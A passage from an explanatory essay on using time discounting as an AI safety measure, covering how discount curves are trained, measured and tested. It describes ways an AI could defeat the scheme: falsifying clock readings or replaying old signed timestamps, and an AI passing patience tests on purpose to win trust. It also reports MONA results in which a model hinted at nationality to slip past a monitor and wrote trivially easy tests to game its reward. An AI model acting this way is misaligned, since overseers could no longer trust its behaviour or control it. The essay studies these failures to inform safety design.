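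This works well when the developers' computer does the discounting and the AI receives only the resulting score. It works less well when the AI discounts inside its own planning, because the AI may be able to change the reading on its way from the timer. Where the elapsed time is recorded also matters. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents they tested accepted a forged record when resuming a saved session. If an AI kept its elapsed time in its saved state, restoring an old copy would also set the clock back.

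*Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes special hardware, attached to the AI, that measures time by an unalterable physical process such as radioactive decay. Such a clock could be accurate enough, since a detector that registers 10,000 decays a second would measure an hour to within about 0.6 seconds. It would also work without a network, so nobody could change its reading by sending a false time signal from outside. The AI couldn't alter the decay itself, but it could lower the reading by interfering with the detector, the counter or the software that passes on the result.

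The proposer of the one-day trading AI suggested setting its deadline by agreement among satellites or deep-space probes. If five sources each had a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a majority were false would be about 0.9%. This protects well against a faulty satellite but much less against the AI, which could falsify all five readings at once by taking over the receiver.

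The same person later proposed launching a probe ten years in advance, carrying a secret key that it would use to sign the current time. The AI would accept only timestamps whose signatures it could verify with the matching public key. Nobody could then forge a timestamp without stealing the secret key or breaking the cryptography. The proposer argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humans would rather collect its shutdown reward than spend years chasing the probe, especially if that reward shrank with time.

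But this AI doesn't need to forge a timestamp. It benefits if the clock shows an earlier time, and it already has genuine signed messages from earlier. It could ignore new messages or replay old ones, because a signature proves who sent a message but not that it is recent. Developers could expose a replay by sending the probe a new random number to include in each reply. But after ten years at 17 kilometres a second, roughly the speed of Voyager 1, the probe would be about five light-hours away, so each reply would take ten hours. A trusted computer nearby could do the same job in a fraction of a second.

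A better rule is to give the AI no reward unless it has a recent timestamp, so that blocking the signal would gain it nothing. Something outside the AI would have to enforce this rule, because an AI that could edit the check could also replace the public key. That separation provides most of the protection, though the signatures also help.

### Fast travel and black holes

Relativity would let an AI change how much time passes for it without tampering with a clock. A fast-moving clock records less time than one that stays on Earth, and so does a clock close to a very heavy object such as a black hole. At 87% of the speed of light, an AI would experience 50 hours while 100 hours passed on Earth. If it discounted by its own elapsed time, with a half-life of one hour, and its factories on Earth kept working, the reward from a takeover would be 50 half-lives away instead of 100.

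This is far beyond present technology. To save the 21 minutes that would make the 100-hour plan worthwhile, the AI would have to travel for the whole period at about 8% of the speed of light, more than a hundred times as fast as any spacecraft has flown. Using the Earth's gravity would save even less time, since a clock on the Earth's surface loses only about 22 milliseconds a year compared with one far out in space.

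A commenter on the time penalty proposed measuring time in a reference frame set by the AI's initial position and motion. In that frame, moving can't give the AI more time to think before the deadline than staying still would, apart from small effects of gravity. The commenter also suggested using the smaller of the frame's time and the AI's own elapsed time, to guard against exotic possibilities such as wormholes. This rule would keep the AI from getting too much time to think, as intended, if it means stopping at whichever limit comes first.

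Applying the rule directly to the delay, though, would have the opposite effect. The AI could reduce its measured delay by reducing either number, and fast travel reduces its own elapsed time. A discounting AI should therefore use the larger number. The travelling AI's prize would then still be 100 half-lives away, and if the AI somehow experienced more time than passed in the frame, the extra time would count too.

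Miller and Yampolskiy consider how time dilation would affect an AI in conflict with its own later selves. If an earlier self had partly bound the AI to an old plan, the AI might travel very fast or pass near a black hole to change how much time had elapsed for it. It might also forgo a trip of either kind that it would otherwise have made. The earlier self would have to foresee these countermeasures when it chose how to bind its successors.

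They also imagine an AI that sends a copy of itself to another solar system. Suppose both copies have frozen the same hyperbolic curve, so that each one's half-life grows with the time since the change. If the traveller is away for ten years of Earth time at 87% of the speed of light, only five years pass for it. When it returns, its half-life is about five years and the other copy's is about ten. If both could choose between a prize now and one ten times as large in 60 years, the copy that stayed at home would wait and the traveller would not. Two copies with exponential curves would still agree, because their half-lives don't depend on how long they have been running.

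## Whether a chosen discount curve can be trained in and checked

Developers can't directly set a half-life in a large neural network. They choose a discount factor for the training program, and the network learns whatever way of making decisions scores well under it. The factor stays in the training program, so the finished system may discount the future quite differently.

### What the training discount settles

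During training, the program adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action, then adjusts the network to make actions with high totals more likely. Suppose every choice in training is between 1 unit now and 2 units three steps later, and γ is 0.9. Waiting is worth 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, so the network learns to wait. A network that had learned γ = 0.99, a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.1, or no discounting would also wait. All these networks would score equally well in training, but they would choose differently over much longer delays, which training never covered and on which a takeover plan depends.

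The gap remains even when training ignores the future completely. *MONA* describes training each action only on its immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ to 0, and notes that the agents can still behave in ways that work over long periods. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time but write coherent paragraphs. Krueger and colleagues also trained agents with γ = 0, and some still learned to cooperate with their later selves.

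Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) observe in *Why wait?* that reinforcement learning developers choose γ mostly for computational convenience. The γ in a system's documentation is therefore weak evidence of how patient the system is.

### Agents with the curve in the program

A more direct approach is to build an agent that calculates discounted values every time it acts. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) did this with a planning agent that already knew how its environment worked. At any step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or go six steps without a reward to collect 1,000. Over 200 steps, always waiting earned 33,000 and always taking the 4 earned 792.

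With an exponential curve, the agent waited when γ was 0.6 or more and took the reward of 4 when γ was 0.4 or less. At γ = 0.5 it wavered, even though a reward of 1,000 six steps away is worth about 16 at that rate and an endless run of 4s is worth only 8. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to errors in the agent's search, which samples possible futures instead of examining them all. With an anchored curve, the agent grew more patient as it aged, as the theory predicts. It took the 4s for about 100 steps, then began to mix the two options, and eventually always waited.

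The hyperbolic results that Lamont and colleagues report don't fit their formula. Even at k = 3, the most impatient setting, the reward of 1,000 is worth about 53 and ten rewards of 4 in a row are worth only about 7, so the agent should have waited at every setting. They report that the agent took the 4 when k was 1.8 or less and waited when k was higher, though a higher k means more impatience. Something in the search, the code or the write-up must differ from the formula. Developers would need to test an agent's choices even if they had written its discount curve themselves.

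Agents that learn by trial and error usually rely on a shortcut. They estimate the value of a situation as the next reward plus γ times the value of the situation that follows. This requires the same γ at every step, so it doesn't work directly for a hyperbolic curve. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, got around the problem by building the hyperbolic curve out of exponential ones. If we average γ^(kt) over every γ between 0 and 1, we get

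1/(1 + kt)

For example, with k = 1 and t = 2, the average of γ² is 1/3, the hyperbolic weight for a delay of two steps. The agent learns a separate value for each of several γs and combines the values.

In a small test where longer paths had larger rewards but carried an unknown risk of death, the hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best exponential agent. The hyperbolic agent also beat a strong exponential one in 14 of 19 Atari games. But an agent that learned the same set of values and acted on an exponential curve did about as well. The improvement came from learning over several horizons at once, so the game scores didn't show which curve an agent was using.

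Fedus and colleagues built an agent that restarts its hyperbolic curve at every step, which makes it time-inconsistent. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) built a version that tracks the time and keeps using the discount weights it had at the start.

Moghimi and colleagues trained time-consistent and time-inconsistent agents on 50 Atari games, with 40 million frames per game. The time-consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a mean gain of about 40% and a median gain of 18%. It still did better than an inconsistent agent that could also see the time, so the benefit didn't come only from having a clock.

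These results are awkward for the safety proposal because the better agent is the one that becomes more patient as it runs, so developers who chose between the two by score would pick it. Moghimi and colleagues describe a modification that would limit this growth in patience, though they introduced it to keep the mathematics sound in tasks that never end. It caps the ratio of each step's weight to the previous step's. With k = 1 and a cap of 0.9, the curve becomes exponential after eight steps, and the half-life never exceeds 6.6 steps.

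### Short-horizon training without impatient goals

MONA, developed at Google DeepMind, limits what training can teach an agent instead of making it impatient. After each step, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an approval score based on how useful an overseer expects the step to be later. Training never credits a step with the rewards that follow it. The agent can therefore learn long plans that the overseer understands, but it has no incentive to learn a trick that the overseer would miss and that earns reward only several steps later.

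The researchers tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two tasks of two steps each. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on tests the researchers had withheld.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then used the rewritten version to make a decision. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model hinted at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model's decisions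 didn't depend on nationality.

The overseer's approval has to be a forecast. When the researchers instead had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval score, the hinting returned.

An impatient AI would see almost no value in starting a year-long project, while a MONA-trained AI would start one if it had learned that the overseer approved of such steps. But if the MONA-trained AI had picked up a long-term goal elsewhere, perhaps from the human writing it was first trained on, it would lack the impatience that might stop it from pursuing a takeover. MONA's horizon is also measured in steps, and a single step can start something that runs for months. The researchers acknowledge that very long or consequential steps are hard for an overseer to judge.

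### What language models choose

Nobody set out to give today's language models a discount curve, but *Utility Engineering* (2025) tried to measure one by offering models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as the $1,000. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. More capable models came closer to the hyperbolic curve. If this pattern carries over to an AI's own goals, developers who want exponential discounting would have to train against a tendency that grows with capability.

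The evidence for a stable curve is mixed. The main analysis in *Utility Engineering* excluded any model whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested smaller sums and found that most models, including several trained to reason at length, didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew. Studies also disagree about how patient the models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to choices over delays of a month to 50 years and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do.

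*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, based on a questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and more money some days later. The table gives the estimated k and the half-life it implies.

| Who answered | k per day | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |
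| People (control group) | 0.013 | 77 days |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 40 days |

Further testing cast doubt on the models' apparent patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues next varied the later sum in each question to find where a model would switch. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it had a switching point in only 10 of the 27 questions, compared with 26 when it answered directly. In one case it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, citing the usefulness of immediate money. That choice implies a half-life of less than nine hours, whereas the model's questionnaire answers implied one of 400 days.

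The same study came close to testing a hard cutoff. It offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and some versions set a deadline of one to five years that only the first option could meet. Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Among the 30 models tested, only leading ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. So stating a deadline in a prompt is not enough to give a weaker model a cutoff.

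These answers also may not reflect the model's own preferences. *EconEvals* (2025) asks a model to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and converts its choices into an annual interest rate. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a lower rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and chose more consistently, which may show only that it gives better financial advice. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model switched to the later payment, and its explanation attributed the choice to a common pattern, often called hyperbolic discounting. That explanation may repeat textbook material.

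All these studies state delays in calendar time, from days to decades, so they are relevant only to wall-clock discounting. The models also didn't have to wait for anything. The experiments with game-playing and planning agents measured delay in steps, and none of this work tested a preference about computation.

### Reading and steering the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the part of Qwen3-4B that determines whether it chooses a sooner or later reward. They copied some of the model's internal activity from one run into another with a different time horizon and checked whether the choice changed. This and three other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, in the upper half of the network. At layer 26, a simple classifier distinguished short-term from long-term preferences with 99% accuracy.

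They then added a fixed pattern of activity to the model while it was running. Adding it at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and reversing the pattern shifted the model toward short-term answers. Making the pattern slightly stronger made the text worse.

This is good evidence that developers can influence how a model weighs time without retraining it. But the experiment only shifted a general leaning. Developers who wanted a half-life of one hour would need to control how much weight the model gave to each delay. The same layers also held information about whether a chain of reasoning was reliable, so activity there doesn't measure patience alone.

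### What choices can reveal

A complete record of an AI's choices may not be enough to work out its rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that many different sets of rewards fit the same behaviour, even when an observer knows the agent's discount curve and how often it takes each action in every situation.

Suppose an agent gives a reward one step away half its full weight. It can take 10 now and stop, or it can take a second option that continues for one more step. If the second option pays 0 now and 16 on the next step, it is worth 8 to the agent. If it pays 8 now and nothing later, it is also worth 8. The agent takes the 10 in both cases, so an observer can't tell from its choice which set of rewards it has. If the developers then raise the weight on the next step to 0.9, the second option becomes worth 14.4 in the first case, and the agent takes it. In the second case, the option is still worth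 8, and the agent keeps taking the 10.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment whenever the old and new curves give the next step different weights. Their result covers both exponential and hyperbolic curves. It undermines EulersApprentice's plan to start with a very short half-life and lengthen it as trust grows. An AI's behaviour at a half-life of one minute may fit goals that would lead to very different behaviour at a half-life of one day.

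Developers who don't know the curve face a harder problem, and Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong one. Suppose one AI values x paperclips at x and halves their value every day, while another values them at x² and quarters their value every day. The second AI's value for any single delivery of paperclips is always the square of the first's, so both rank all such deliveries in the same order, even though the first has a half-life of a day and the second half a day. Developers can tell the two apart by offering them gambles. Given a choice between 6 paperclips for certain and a 50% chance of 10, the first AI takes the 6 and the second takes the gamble.

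An AI's beliefs can also make it look impatient. Tannira and Bettencourt show that a reward that grows slowly has the same effect on choices as a steeper discount. An AI that turns down a week-long plan may therefore be patient but expect too little from the plan, and it might accept a better one.

Fear of shutdown is a more dangerous source of confusion, because an AI that faces a constant risk of shutdown makes the same choices as one that discounts exponentially, until it finds a way to remove the risk. To tell the two apart, developers would have to lower the risk, make sure the AI believed it was lower, and see whether the AI became more willing to wait.

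### Testing for a half-life of one hour

Suppose developers want an AI to discount exponentially with a half-life of one hour, and they know that it values paperclips in proportion to their number. They could offer it 1 paperclip now or 100 in ten hours. The intended AI would take the 1, because the 100 would be worth only about 0.1 paperclips now. A hyperbolic AI with the same half-life would value the 100 at about 9 paperclips now, so it would wait.

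A different test would show which clock the AI uses. If it always took 60 steps an hour in training, a half-life of one hour and a half-life of 60 steps would have produced the same choices. The developers could run it ten times as fast and offer it 1 paperclip now or 100 in two hours. An AI that counts hours would value the 100 at 25 and wait. An AI that counts steps would take the 1, because the 100 would be 1,200 steps, or 20 half-lives, away and worth about 0.0001.

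Tests like these can't check the part of the curve that matters most for a takeover. Imagine an AI whose weights halve every hour for 20 hours and then stay at about one-millionth forever. It would behave as intended in every choice between 1 paperclip now and up to a million later, but it would wait any length of time for a takeover worth 10³⁰ paperclips. Developers could ask the AI about a prize that large but couldn't deliver one, and its answer might not match what it would do if the prize were real.

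A patient AI could also pass the test on purpose, giving up the 100 paperclips to win its developers' trust. A failed test therefore shows that the intended curve is missing, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it is there.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's internal activity as it runs and intervening if it drifts from the intended preference. This might expose an AI that was only acting impatient. But to calibrate the monitor, developers would need activity from a model that really was impatient, and they would first have to confirm that model's discount curve in some other way.
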